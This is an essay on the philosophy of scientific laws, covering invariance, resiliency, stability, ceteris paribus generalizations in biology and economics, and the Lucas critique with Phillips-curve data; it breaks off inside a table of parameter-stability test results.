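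Woodward says that van der Waals's equation holds wherever the ideal gas law does, and in other circumstances as well. This gives a clear sense in which it is invariant under a larger range of changes. Where a range ends depends on how much error we tolerate. If we accept an error of 1 per cent, the ideal gas law holds down to a little over 10 litres. Van der Waals's equation also fails at around 0.13 litres and 300 K, where it implies that compressing the carbon dioxide further would lower its pressure. In fact, some of the gas turns to liquid there, and the pressure stays the same.

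### Explanatory depth

If we explain a gas's pressure at 1 litre with van der Waals's equation, we can also say what the pressure would have been at many other volumes, including some at which the ideal gas law is badly wrong. Hitchcock and Woodward call an explanation deeper when it rests on a more invariant generalization, because it lets us answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

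Robustness is a kind of generality, but it concerns other possible states of the same object, not other objects. Learning that a million more springs follow the formula for our spring would not help us understand our spring any better. We would understand it better with a theory of its material that also implied what would happen if we heated or overstretched it.

We can often deepen an explanation by turning a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law of free fall is h = 4.9t², where h is the height of the drop in metres and t is the time it takes in seconds. The law fails on Mars, where the coefficient would be about 1.9, and for drops from heights comparable to the Earth's radius. Newton's laws imply a formula that includes the planet's mass and radius, so it remains correct when these change.

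But we cannot measure depth just by counting the interventions under which a formula is correct. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a gerrymandered version of Galileo's law by adding a term that is zero at a chosen list of heights but not between them. If the actual height is on the list, the formula is correct for that drop and would be correct for a drop from any other listed height. They compare it to a broken watch that shows the right time twice a day, and suggest that an explanatory formula should hold for all values sufficiently close to the actual one.

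A deeper generalization can also be less accurate. A rule of thumb fitted to one case may predict that case better than a deeper theory that leaves out some of the case's details. So even when two generalizations are about the same thing, it may not be obvious which explains it better overall.

### Resiliency

Brian Skyrms had proposed a different measure of robustness in the 1970s. It applies to probabilities, and measures how little the probability of a statement q changes when we take further facts into account. Choose a list of statements, and let e be any combination of them using "and", "or" and "not" that is consistent both with q and with its denial. The resiliency of Pr(q) is then

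> 1 − max |Pr(q) − Pr(q | e)|,

where Pr(q | e) is the probability of q given e, and the maximum is over all such combinations. Resiliency is 1 if nothing on the list makes any difference to the probability of q.

For example, suppose you are certain that one coin is fair. Another coin is biased, and you think its chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. For each coin, your probability that the next toss lands heads is 0.5. Let the list contain only the statement that an earlier toss landed heads. For the fair coin, learning whether this is true doesn't change your probability, so the resiliency is 1. For the biased coin, the probability of heads is (0.9² + 0.1²)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82 given an earlier head and 0.18 given an earlier tail. The largest change is 0.32, so the resiliency is 0.68. Resiliency is always relative to a list of facts. If we add another earlier toss to this list,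 two heads in a row raise the probability to 0.89, and the resiliency falls to 0.61.

Skyrms and Karel Lambert later identified the necessity of laws with resiliency. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, objects that resiliency concerns our beliefs, while invariance concerns what would happen in the world. In the case of the biased coin, learning that the earlier toss landed tails should lower your probability that the next will land heads. But if an earlier toss that in fact landed heads had landed tails, the coin's bias would have been the same, and so would the chance of heads on the next toss.

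Woodward gives examples of resilience without invariance and of the reverse. Our belief that no human beings live on other planets of the solar system is very resilient, because we have so much evidence for it that few discoveries would shake our confidence. Yet people could make it false by founding a colony on Mars. Conversely, Woodward would lose much of his confidence in general relativity if he learned that most experts in 2050 will reject it, but its equations could still be highly invariant.

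Skyrms also used resiliency to analyse objective chance, so the probabilities need not be anyone's opinions. But even with objective probabilities, conditioning on a fact differs from supposing that someone brought it about. A storm may be much more likely given that the barometer is falling, even though forcing the needle down would not affect the weather.

Resiliency and invariance sometimes fit the same case. Skyrms cites Max Planck's remark that all attempts to affect a uranium atom's probability of decay have failed as an example of resiliency. Woodward thinks it is at least as natural to treat it as an example of invariance, because Planck was talking about physical changes such as heating the atom, not about acquiring more evidence. The remark supports a link between laws and robustness on either reading, but it supports a counterfactual claim only on Woodward's.

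### Mitchell's dimensions

Sandra Mitchell also wants to replace the division between laws and accidents with differences of degree. In *Dimensions of Scientific Law* (2000), she proposes comparing generalizations along several dimensions. One is how far the conditions a generalization depends on persist across space and time. (She calls this stability, but "persistence" avoids confusion with Lange's stable sets, which are unrelated.) Another is strength, which is greater if a cause always produces its effect than if it does so only with some probability. A third is how abstract the generalization is. She is willing to call a generalization with exceptions a law if it helps people predict, explain and intervene.

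The conservation of mass-energy is near one end of the scale of persistence, "all the coins in Goodman's pocket are copper" is near the other, and Mendel's laws of heredity are somewhere between. Woodward agrees with Mitchell that there are intermediate cases, but he thinks persistence is the wrong thing to measure. Every region of space contains background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, because all of it has a common origin in the early universe. This regularity is extremely persistent. But changing the temperature of the radiation in one region would not change it anywhere else, so the regularity cannot explain the temperature in a particular place. Conversely, the formula for a spring may be highly invariant even if only one such spring ever exists.

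Mitchell and Woodward also disagree about the least robust generalizations. On Mitchell's view, the generalization that all the coins in Goodman's pocket are copper differs from the conservation of energy only in degree. Woodward agrees that robustness comes in degrees, but thinks a generalization must meet a threshold to explain anything. The coin generalization would not hold under any intervention that puts a non-copper coin in the pocket, so on his view it does not explain, even poorly, why a coin in the pocket is copper.

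Woodward is right that persistence cannot separate explanatory generalizations from others, since it depends on what actually happens and not on what would have happened. But persistence still matters to someone who has found that one spring follows a formula and wants to know whether the next one will too. Mitchell included persistence because she was interested in how people apply knowledge from one place in another, and for that it helps to know how widely the necessary conditions occur.

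### Lange's difference in kind

Woodward concludes that laws differ from the formula for a spring only in degree. Laws apply to more kinds of system and are invariant under a larger and more important range of changes. Their limits are also easier to describe. Newton's law of gravity, for example, breaks down in strong gravitational fields and at speeds that are a significant fraction of the speed of light, whereas there is no short list of all the ways to ruin a spring.

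Lange thinks the boundary is sharp, because a set of truths is either stable or not. His example of the copper wires, which would still have been copper if copper had been an insulator, might also seem to count against comparing ranges at all.

That example does not refute Woodward, who compares ranges directly only where one contains the other, as with the gas laws. He admits that for many pairs of generalizations neither range contains the other, and there he relies on which changes matter most in a given science. Physicists, for example, expect fundamental laws to hold under shifts in place and time. Lange could ask, as he did about nomic preservation, what makes these changes special. Woodward answers that scientists have discovered which relationships hold under which changes, and expect new theories to be as robust. This is a reasonable basis for comparison within physics, but it does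 not place every truth on a single scale.

Lange and Woodward also use the word "law" differently. Lange's laws are truths without exceptions, while Woodward follows scientists in calling the ideal gas law a law even though it is only approximately true and only within limits. Much of their disagreement arises because Lange asks what the necessity of laws consists in, while Woodward asks what makes a generalization useful for explanation and control. Woodward also draws a sharp line, between generalizations that are invariant under some interventions and those that are invariant under none. The pedal regularity is invariant under some interventions but belongs to no stable set that Lange would recognise as a set of laws, so both philosophers can be right about it.

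Lange and Woodward differ over whether a single failure of robustness matters. If Hall is right that the laws might have been different had Jesus walked on water, Lange's criterion fails, while Woodward only has to say that the laws are invariant under a slightly smaller range of changes. But Woodward's notion of invariance does not apply to the law that nothing can accelerate past the speed of light. He says that this law is highly invariant in another, more intuitive sense, because no physically possible change would disrupt it. Physically possible changes are usually understood as those the laws allow, so this sense of invariance is close to nomic preservation and has the same circularity that Lange was trying to avoid.

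In *Laws*, Woodward (2018) later describes laws more broadly as generalizations that remain invariant under various changes. *Laws of Nature and Their Modal Surface Structure* similarly explains the natural necessity of laws by their invariance under several kinds of circumstances. On this approach, how necessary a generalization is depends on how much change it can withstand. Someone who thinks that laws would have held no matter what, in the sense Lange tries to capture, will find this too weak.

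### Psillos's objection

Stathis Psillos argued in a 2004 article that counterfactuals need laws, and he objects that Woodward cannot do without them. We can see what happens when somebody carries out an intervention, but most of the interventions that make a generalization invariant never take place. For example, nobody may ever change the resistance of a particular piece of wire. We still believe that if someone had halved it and kept the voltage the same, the current would have doubled. Experiments on other wires are evidence for this, but they do not make it true. Psillos thinks that laws do. Without a law, the results on the other wires could be a long coincidence that implies nothing about this one.

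Woodward (2000) argues that for X to cause Y is just for Y to change under a suitable intervention on X, and he denies that interventions must reveal something more basic. Because he does not aim to reduce causal claims to non-causal ones, he does not think he has to define his counterfactuals in other terms. Besides, laws would provide such a definition only if we could say what a law is without using counterfactuals. In a note for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls Lewis's best-summary account the most promising attempt to do this, and refers readers to criticisms of it. More recently, in *Physical Modality, Laws and Counterfactuals*, Woodward (2017) rejects both that account and those that appeal to special entities such as Armstrong's relations between universals.

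This answers the charge that Woodward has left out a step in a reduction, since he was not attempting one. But someone could agree that no reduction is possible and still ask what in the world makes the counterfactual about the wire true. Armstrong and Maudlin can point to laws, whereas Woodward can only repeat that the current depends on the resistance. In the encyclopedia note, he allows that underlying laws and mechanisms may give a better account of what causal claims mean.

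Even if Psillos is right, an explanatory generalization need not itself be a law. The laws that govern metal may make it true that a certain spring would pull harder if someone stretched it further. But the formula for that spring is still an accident, because its maker could have used thicker wire.

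## Generalizations with exceptions in biology and the social sciences

Biologists and economists rely on many generalizations that have exceptions and that would have been false if history had gone differently. Woodward can say that such a generalization explains things if it is invariant under some interventions, without deciding whether it is a law. Other philosophers have asked whether a science can have laws of its own when everything it studies is a product of evolution or of human history.

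### Rules that evolution makes and breaks

Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, argues that there are no laws of biology. Some generalizations about living things belong to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or follow from them and initial conditions. The rest, he says, describe contingent outcomes of evolution, which nothing in nature made necessary.

His main example is Mendel's law of segregation. Sexual organisms carry their genes in pairs, and according to the law, half of an organism's gametes (sperm or egg cells) receive one member of a given pair and half receive the other. But the way an organism forms gametes is itself inherited. Some genes promote the equal split and others bias it, so mutation and natural selection can make the equal split more or less common. Biased splits already occur in many species.

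Under nomic preservation, Mendel's generalization is not a law. If early sexual organisms had lived in conditions that favoured a biased split, which no law of physics or chemistry rules out, the equal split might never have become common. For the same reason, the generalization would not be a law even if it had no actual exceptions.

Evolution can undo a rule when conditions change. Beatty thinks biological generalizations are also contingent in a stronger sense, because evolution can produce different results from the same starting point under the same selection pressures. Mutations arise by chance, and organisms can usually solve a problem in more than one way. Darwin thought that the many kinds of orchid descended from one species that needed insects to cross-fertilize it, and that different parts of the flower evolved to lure or trap insects in different orchids. Bergmann's rule says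 that within a species of warm-blooded vertebrate, the races in colder climates tend to be larger, since a large body loses heat more slowly. But thicker fur or a habit of burrowing also keeps an animal warm, and biologists use such alternatives to explain the rule's many exceptions.

Elliott Sober and Marc Ereshefsky object that organisms with biased splits might fall outside the scope of Mendel's law, and so not make it false. Perhaps the real law is that sexual organisms split their genes equally in whatever circumstances favour doing so. Beatty replies that natural selection might produce another solution even in those circumstances. He accepts that it might be a law that any organism with certain genes, in certain environments, will split its genes equally. But to be sure that no other gene could interfere, we would have to describe the whole chain of chemical reactions from the genes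 to the gametes, and Beatty would then call the result a law of chemistry.

That last step depends partly on where we draw the border between the sciences. Waters distinguishes generalizations about how a kind of biological entity behaves from those about how such entities are distributed in the living world. Beatty's argument is strongest against the second kind, such as the claim that nearly all sexual species split their genes equally.

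### Laws for the purposes of a field

Alexander Rosenberg makes a similar argument about the buckeye butterfly, whose wings have eyespots that deter birds. Birds might evolve so that the eyespots no longer fool them, and the butterflies might then evolve a foul taste instead. Even if this never happens, it could, so Rosenberg concludes that "buckeyes have eyespots" is not a law.

Lange, in *The autonomy of functional biology*, replies that Rosenberg assumes what he needs to prove. Rosenberg requires a law of biology to hold under every supposition consistent with the laws of physics and the principles of natural selection. But someone who thinks there are further laws of biology will want admissible suppositions to be consistent with those too. As Lange defines stability, each set of truths determines its own range of suppositions, so the laws of physics have no special role in setting the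 range for biology.

To apply stability to biology, Lange has to allow for exceptions. A ceteris paribus generalization is meant to hold "other things being equal". In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (2002), Lange suggests it need only be reliable, meaning close enough to the truth for the purposes at hand. For example, scientists discovered Boyle's law, that a gas's pressure times its volume is constant, before they knew that the size of the molecules causes small deviations from it. They only had to know about influences that were common and large enough to matter.

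He then calls a set of generalizations, together with its logical consequences, stable for the purposes of a field if and only if:

1. all its members are of interest to the field;
2. all of them are reliable for the field's purposes;
3. all of them would still have been reliable under every supposition that is of interest to the field and consistent with the set.

Lange's example comes from island biogeography, which studies the species living on separated patches of habitat. According to the area law, the number of species S of a given group on an island of area A is, other things being equal,

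> S = cAᶻ,

where c and z are constants for that group of species and that group of islands. On the leading explanation, species on larger islands have larger populations, which are less likely to die out by chance, and larger islands are also easier for stray animals to hit.

Suppose that z is 0.25. If one island has ten times the area of another, the ratio of their species numbers is

> c(10A)⁰·²⁵ / cA⁰·²⁵ = 10⁰·²⁵ ≈ 1.78.

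Under the species-area law with an exponent of 0.25, if an island has 40 species, we should expect about 71 on an island with ten times the area. An island would need 16 times the area to have twice as many species. The law also implies that the first island would have had about 34 species if it had been half as large.

The "other things being equal" clause covers factors such as distance from the mainland and variety of habitat. But it does not have to cover everything that could make the law fail. Lange sorts the suppositions roughly as follows:

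| Supposition | Consistent with physics? | Must the area law still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Montserrat is half as large | Yes | Yes |
| The ancient continent of Gondwanaland never broke up | Yes | Yes |
| The Earth has no magnetic field | Yes | No, ecologists ignore this |
| The Earth has no Moon | Yes | No, ecologists ignore this |
| Many species can fly and navigate like aeroplanes | Yes | No, the field's other laws exclude this |
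| Some birds have an organ that slightly weakens gravity | No | Yes |

Without a magnetic field, cosmic rays might have prevented life from arising, in which case islands of every size would have had no species. Lange thinks this possibility is a matter for geophysicists, not ecologists. The supposition about navigation is different, because ecologists do care how animals get about. But the stable set would also have to include the principle that wider gaps are harder to cross, and animals that navigated like aeroplanes would violate that principle.

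Lange bases a more ambitious claim on the last row. If some birds had had an anti-gravity organ that helped them take off, the laws of physics would not have held, but the area law still would have, since small islands would still have been small targets. Lange concludes from this that the area law, if it is a law, does not get its necessity from physics. An ecological explanation of why Mauritius has about as many bird species as it does would then include something that no physical account could supply.

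This argument is less convincing than the definition. An ecologist may want to know what would have happened if birds had been able to take off more easily, but she probably doesn't care whether the reason is weaker gravity or stronger muscles. If she doesn't, her supposition is consistent with physics after all.

### Could any accident qualify?

Lange lets a field ignore some suppositions, which risks counting too many generalizations as laws. A discipline devoted to the coins in Clinton's pocket might ask what would have happened if Mars had been elsewhere, but never what would have happened if someone had offered him a quarter. "All the coins in the pocket are dimes" would then be stable for that discipline's purposes. If a field ignored every supposition, every reliable generalization that interested it would be a law.

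Lange considers the charge that his account allows "a radical relativism about natural law". He answers that a field's purposes include explanation as well as prediction, so its laws have to capture the main causes. If there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies give off, then no generalization about phlogiston is a law, however well it predicts. This requirement does not directly exclude the generalization about the dimes, which really are in the pocket. But anyone who wanted to explain why they are all dimes would have to ask what Clinton would have done with a quarter, so a field that aims to explain is not free to choose which suppositions to ignore.

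In a real science, the restriction also leaves plenty of generalizations that fail. Suppose that no island in a certain group is larger than 500 square miles. Ecologists care about what would have happened if the sea level had been lower, and in that case several of the islands might have formed a single, larger one. So we cannot make the size limit a law of island biogeography by adding it to the area law. The area law might fail as well, and Lange leaves it to ecologists to find out whether a few main causes determine the number of species, or whether currents, storms, predators and the shape of each island matter so much that they have to study islands one by one.

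So whether a generalization counts as a law depends largely, but not entirely, on which suppositions the field is interested in. Lange says that a doctor may blame a patient's death on smoking but not on human evolution, so facts about human anatomy can be laws for medicine even though evolution could have made them false. By the same reasoning, Mendel's generalization might be a law for a doctor advising a couple about an inherited disease, but it could not be one for a biologist who studies why the equal split evolved, because she is interested in suppositions under which it fails. Beatty and Lange can therefore agree about what would have happened in each case and disagree only about whether to call the generalization a law.

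This version of stability gives up one of the original's main attractions, that nobody had to choose a range of suppositions. A historian of Washington's presidency could now say that historians in his field take the presidency for granted. Lange's answer depends on our being able to tell what matters to a field from the questions its researchers ask, before we check which generalizations survive. His own example is not entirely clear on this point. He leaves deliberate human intervention out of island biogeography, but he also says that people use the area law to plan nature reserves, and they may well want to know what would happen if someone moved species from one reserve to another. The same worry arises about a legal system or a game, whose participants also take some things for granted.

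### The law of demand

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* gives an example from economics that it calls the law of demand. Under perfect competition, if demand for a commodity increases while the quantity supplied stays the same, its price rises. Roberts, in *There are no Laws of the Social Sciences* (2004), discusses a version of this law and argues that neither it nor any other social generalization is a law:

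1. If there are any social laws, they are hedged. That is, they hold unless something interferes, and nobody can list everything that would count as interference.
2. There are no hedged laws.
3. So there are no social laws.

In support of the first premise, Roberts points out that a price may fail to rise because the government controls it, because sellers have not noticed the change in demand, or because they do not want to charge sick people more for medicine. He also argues more generally that very different physical systems can all be markets, and that what a market does next depends on its physical details. One possible market is on a planet that a comet will destroy in a few hours. In another, the molecules in people's brains happen to be arranged so that everyone will soon give up their possessions. No informative economic generalization covers these cases as well as ordinary ones.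 An economic generalization may still be true if such cases never arise, but it would have failed in circumstances that the laws of nature allow, so Roberts thinks it is too fragile to be a law. We could exclude the cases by describing them physically, but the result would no longer be a law of economics.

To support the second premise, Roberts considers what "interference" could mean. If it means any case in which the price does not rise, the law is trivial. If it means anything we can identify as a cause of the price's not rising, laws become too easy to find. Whenever a sphere is not magnetic, something about its molecules explains why, so it would be a law that all spheres are magnetic unless something interferes. If we can list the interfering factors, the law is not hedged, and if we have no idea what they are, we have not stated anything.

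The remaining possibility is that we understand "interference" without being able to define it. Earman and Roberts argued in 1999 that nobody had acceptably explained how to save such laws from triviality. Lange replied that people can often give good reasons for counting something as an interference without first checking whether the generalization failed. For example, suppose Jones says he can run a four-minute mile, except on a muddy track or with an injured leg "or something like that". If he fails on a good track in perfect health, he cannot excuse himself by saying it was the third Sunday in March.

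Roberts is willing to accept this for physics. A metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature unless something interferes, and a physicist can tell in advance that hammering on the ends of the bar would count. But he doubts that an economist could have the same grasp of every physical state that might upset a market.

On Lange's 2002 account, a hedge has to cover only influences that are common and large enough to matter for the field's purposes. An economist has to know about price controls, but she need not have thought about comets and can say that they are not her concern. Roberts does not list this possibility because he assumes that a hedged law must state a regularity that holds whenever nothing interferes. His argument still shows that the law of demand fails nomic preservation. Whether the law belongs to a set that is stable for economics is a separate question, which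 depends partly on whether people would behave the same way under a new policy.

Roberts does not conclude that social science is unscientific. He discusses Jeffery Paige's study of agrarian societies, which found that commercial haciendas tend to lead to revolts and plantations to labour reforms. Roberts thinks we can use these statistics to form expectations about other societies without first inferring a law. But someone deciding whether to break up a hacienda needs to know what would happen if she did, and she cannot learn that from a correlation alone.

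Harold Kincaid defends social laws in a companion chapter. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law of gravity identifies a force, which is a kind of causal factor. It does not tell us how a body will move if other forces also act on it.
2. So a statement can be a law because it identifies a causal factor, even if other factors often change the outcome.
3. Economists have good evidence that supply and demand are causal factors.
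4. So there are laws in the social sciences.

RealClearScience, a science news site, quotes Kincaid in support of the third premise. He describes supply and demand as causal processes, in which a change in price affects how much people produce and buy. He says that many studies bear this out.

The comparison with gravity is the weakest part of the argument. Earman and Roberts deny that the fundamental laws of physics are hedged. The law of gravity describes one component of the total force, and physicists have an exact rule for adding the components. Economists have no such rule for combining higher demand with sellers' reluctance to profit from an epidemic. Kincaid could reply that we often know that something is a cause before we know how it combines with other causes. That seems right, but it gives more support to the claim that demand affects prices than to the claim that this is a law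 in Roberts's sense. Roberts, unlike Kincaid, requires a law to withstand any change that the laws of nature allow.

### How physics could make ravens reliably black

Even if no biological or social generalization is a law in the strict sense, some are much more robust than others. If there had been another raven, it would have been black, but another coin in a pocket of silver coins might not have been silver. In *Crystallized Regularities*, Gómez Sánchez wants to explain this difference by physics, without giving biology its own kind of necessity.

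She first argues that we cannot do so just by adding conditions to a generalization until it follows from physics. Suppose it happened to rain every other Tuesday one year. If physics is deterministic, some description of earlier conditions guarantees this pattern, but the pattern is still an accident.

She proposes choosing a region and a period, such as the Earth in this century, and slightly altering the state of the world at some moment in that period, for instance by making a bird in Antarctica fly a little more slowly. We then use the laws of physics to work out what happens before and after that moment. The histories that result from such changes make up the region's "modal neighbourhood". A generalization is "crystallized" if it belongs to the summary of the neighbourhood that best balances accuracy, information and simplicity. This adapts Lewis's account of laws, but the summary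 covers many possible histories and can include generalizations with exceptions.

Before ravens existed, a tiny change might have led to brown ravens. By now, almost no small change would affect their colour. But a small change could easily have put a penny in someone's pocket. Gómez Sánchez also imagines a region where ordinary coins happen to land heads 90 per cent of the time. This pattern is a fluke, because a slight disturbance of the air would change many tosses, and the proportion would be much lower in most nearby histories. Some social regularities would qualify as laws, including that English speakers say "hello" when they meet a friend.

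On this view, a generalization can be robust here and now even though evolution could have prevented it, which is what Beatty's examples seem to call for. It also gives us a way of choosing suppositions that does not depend directly on a field's interests. But we still have to decide which region to consider, how large a change counts as small, and how much inaccuracy to accept for the sake of simplicity. Gómez Sánchez leaves these choices open and expects a range of them to work. (She also needs an extra assumption about the past, such as a law that the universe began in a highly ordered state. Otherwise, many of the histories would contain coffee that had warmed up by itself.)

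Averaging over nearby histories could also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose an economic regularity would break down under a certain tax, and governments adopt that tax in very few of these histories. The regularity could still be accurate on average and belong to the best summary, but it would mislead a minister who was considering the tax. Gómez Sánchez expects that a generalization that is accurate across the nearby histories will also hold under most changes to its own variables, but she does not claim to have proved this.

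### Wages and whole distributions

Economists often want to explain a pattern across many people, and the outcome for any one person may not matter to them. Zhang (2026), in *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences*, develops a notion of dependence for such cases. Let X be a social condition and Y an outcome, and let μₓ be the probability distribution that Y would have if X had the value x. Then Y depends on X in Zhang's sense if there are two values x₁ and x₂ for which

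> μₓ₁ ≠ μₓ₂.

This explains something only if the distributions also differ in a feature we want to explain, and do so across the relevant range of background conditions.

Zhang's main example is the effect of labour-market institutions, such as minimum wages and unions, on the distribution of wages. Suppose five workers in a town earn $8, $10, $12, $20 and $30 an hour. If there had been a minimum wage of $11 and nobody had lost or changed jobs, they would have earned $11, $11, $12, $20 and $30. The highest wage would have been about 2.7 times the lowest instead of 3.75 times. Comparing towns with and without a minimum wage isn't enough to find this out, because the towns may differ in other ways. Economists therefore estimate what the distribution would have been, for instance by reweighting the data, and these estimates rest on further assumptions.

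Zhang rejects the objection that we need only explain the wages of individual workers. The wage distribution would follow from a description of each worker's skills, employer and negotiations, but Zhang argues that this description replaces the institutional explanation only if it also tells us how the distribution would have changed under other institutions. It must do this for the same feature of the distribution, over the same range of conditions and at the same level of detail, and we must have grounds for it other than the distribution itself. Listing why each of the five workers earns what she does would not be enough, but a detailed model of hiring and bargaining might be, so Zhang does not claim that social explanations are always irreplaceable.

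Roberts's exceptions are less of a problem for a claim of this kind than for a generalization about every worker, because a few unusual wages need not change the overall pattern. But a minimum wage of $11 makes no difference in a town where everyone already earns at least $12, so the range of background conditions over which the claim holds must exclude such towns. Zhang says the range must come from the practice of the science, not from a choice made afterwards to fit the result. Economists can meet this requirement here, because they can tell from wages before the minimum was introduced that it is too low to matter.

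## Economic regularities under a change of policy

Whether the law of demand is robust enough for economics depends partly on whether people would behave the same way if a government changed its policy. This matters in practice because most of economists' data come from an economy under one set of policies, and governments want to know what would happen under another.

### Autonomy

Haavelmo used the relation between a car's pedal and its speed to make a point about economics. That relation would fail if a part wore out or the road became steep, and the driver could not infer the new relation from the old one. An engineer could work it out from the laws of mechanics, which would still hold.

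The term "autonomy" came from the economist Ragnar Frisch, and Haavelmo tried to make it exact. He considered all the structures an economy might conceivably have, where a structure is a system of relations among the economy's variables. A relation is more autonomous the larger the share of these structures in which it holds. Haavelmo left open how to measure that share, so his definition is open to the same question Lange raised about nomic preservation, which is what changes to consider and why. Haavelmo's practical answer was that economists should look for relations that would survive the changes they can reasonably expect.

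A relation can fit the data perfectly and still have little autonomy. Suppose buyers with a total income of Y want Y − p units of a good at price p, and sellers offer p units. The two amounts are equal when p = Y/2, so in past data the price is always half of income. Now suppose income is 100, the price is 50, and the government limits sales to 50 units. Nothing changes at first. But if income rises to 110, the old relation implies a price of 55, while buyers want exactly 50 units at a price of 60.

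The buyers behave as they did before. The relation p = Y/2 failed because it combined their behaviour with the sellers' behaviour, which the government changed. Haavelmo called such relations confluent and said they are never more autonomous than the relations they derive from.

A confluent relation may hold for decades if nobody interferes with the sellers. So a relation's persistence is not good evidence that it would survive a new policy, unless similar policies were tried in the past. A better fit is not good evidence either. In one of Haavelmo's examples, prices and incomes happen to follow such regular paths that an equation with the wrong coefficients may fit the data better than an approximation to the true demand function. The wrong equation fails as soon as prices or incomes follow a different path.

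The buyers in the example above have fixed habits, but real buyers may not. Haavelmo noticed that someone may plan how she would respond to various prices, then change her plans once a price has changed and she sees things differently. If so, even the relation that describes her behaviour is not autonomous.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, turned this possibility into a general objection to the way economists evaluated policies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

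1. The equations of an economic model describe how people decide what to buy, produce and invest.
2. The best decision for a person usually depends on what she expects to happen, including what she expects the government to do.
3. If a new policy changes what happens, people who understand the change will revise their expectations, and so will decide differently.
4. So a change of policy changes the equations.
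5. So economists cannot use equations estimated under the old policy to compare it with a new one, even if those equations have produced accurate forecasts.

For example, suppose that the following relation holds, with everything in per cent:

> unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Unemployment falls when inflation is higher than expected because firms mistake some of the general rise in prices for extra demand for their own products, and hire more people. If people always expect inflation of 2%, the data will lie on the line

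> unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation.

An economist who knows only this line will advise the government that it can reduce unemployment to 3% by raising inflation to 6%. At first this works. But once people expect inflation of 6%, unemployment returns to 5%, and the data lie on a new line, unemployment = 8 − 0.5 × inflation. If the government then brings inflation back to 2% while people still expect 6%, unemployment rises to 7%.

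The original line was more than a coincidence. Under the old policy, if inflation had unexpectedly been one point higher in some year, unemployment would have been half a point lower. In Woodward's terms, the line was invariant under brief, unexpected changes in inflation, but not under lasting changes that people came to expect.

The equation that includes expected inflation survives the change of policy in this example, but it might not survive every change. In a simple model that Lucas describes, sellers see the price of their own product and have to guess how much of any change in it is due to a change in the general price level. Let τ² be the variance of prices across markets, and σ² the variance of the general price level around what people expected. The effect of unexpected inflation on output is then proportional to

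> τ² / (σ² + τ²).

If the two variances are equal, this fraction is 1/2. If a less predictable policy makes σ² three times as large as τ², the fraction falls to 1/4, and the same amount of unexpected inflation has half the effect. The 0.5 in the example may therefore also depend on policy.

The error can be large. Economists had estimated how much a tax credit for buying equipment would increase firms' investment, assuming that firms would expect the credit to be permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that if the credit was absent for five years on average and then available for one, its introduction would have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought a more realistic assumption would make the figure somewhat smaller.

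Lucas thought that economists could still predict the effects of a new policy if it is a rule that people understand, because they can then work out what people will expect and how they will respond. His argument does not establish how much any particular equation would change. If the change is small, the old equation may still be good enough.

### What happened to the Phillips curve

In 1958 A. W. Phillips found that wages in Britain had risen faster when unemployment was lower, based on data from 1861 to 1957. Two years later, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for the United States, with inflation in place of wage growth. They estimated that stable prices would require unemployment of 5 to 6%, and that reducing unemployment to 3% might require inflation of 4 to 5% a year. Many economists came to treat this "Phillips curve" as a list of options governments could choose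 from. In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected that lasting inflation would not keep unemployment low, because people would come to expect it.

The official annual averages for the United States include the following:

| Year | Unemployment | Consumer price inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 1963 | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 1975 | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 1979 | 5.8% | 11.3% |

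In the 1960s, inflation rose as unemployment fell, as the Phillips curve implied. In 1979, unemployment was almost the same as in 1963, but inflation was ten percentage points higher. Lucas remarked that the economic models of the time had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation but not the later shift in the curve.

The timing fits his explanation. Schorfheide (2003) estimated a model in which monetary policy can switch between regimes, and found that the United States entered a high-inflation regime in the early 1970s and left it in the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. But oil prices also rose steeply in 1973–74 and 1979, and such rises can increase inflation and unemployment together even if expectations about policy stay the same. Some Keynesian economists thought these kinds of shocks explained most of what happened. So these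 figures refute the idea of a single fixed curve, but we cannot determine from them how much of the shift was due to policy.

In *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (2022), Jonathon Hazell and colleagues compared US states, using data from 1978 onwards, to separate the slope of the curve from changes in expectations. All the states have the same central bank, so a change in what people expect of it in the long run affects them all and largely cancels out in the comparison. They found that the curve was nearly flat even in the early 1980s and has become only slightly flatter since. They concluded that inflation fell so sharply under Volcker mainly because people changed their expectations about long-run policy. If they are right, the slope of the curve changed much less than its position did under a large change of policy.

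However, the slope of the Phillips curve may depend on other conditions. US inflation fell from 9.1% in June 2022 to 3.0% in June 2023, while unemployment was 3.6% in both months. Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson argued in 2023 that the curve is steep when there are more job vacancies than unemployed people, and flat otherwise. A slope estimated when jobs were scarce would then be a poor guide to a labor shortage, much as the ideal gas law is a poor guide to a highly compressed gas. But supply problems after the pandemic also pushed up prices and then eased, so this episode is as hard to interpret as the 1970s.

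### Do structural parameters stay fixed?

Many economists responded to the critique by building models on people's preferences, technology and explicit expectations. They hoped that the parameters of such models, often called "deep" or structural, would stay the same when policy changed. *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) tests whether they do.

They used US data from 1966 to 1997 and compared three small models of inflation, output and interest rates. In the backward-looking model, inflation and output depend on their own past values. In the two forward-looking models, they depend on what people expect, and one of these also allows shocks to persist from one quarter to the next. Estrella and Fuhrer estimated two versions of each model. In one, the parameters for inflation and output could change at dates when the Federal Reserve had changed its methods or its chairman,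 and in the other they stayed the same throughout. They then asked whether the more flexible version fitted the data better than chance would explain. They also repeated the test for a single change at an unknown date. The resulting p-values were as follows, where a small value is evidence that the parameters changed:

| Model | Change in 1979 | Changes in 1979, 1982 and 1987 | One change, date unknown |
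|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
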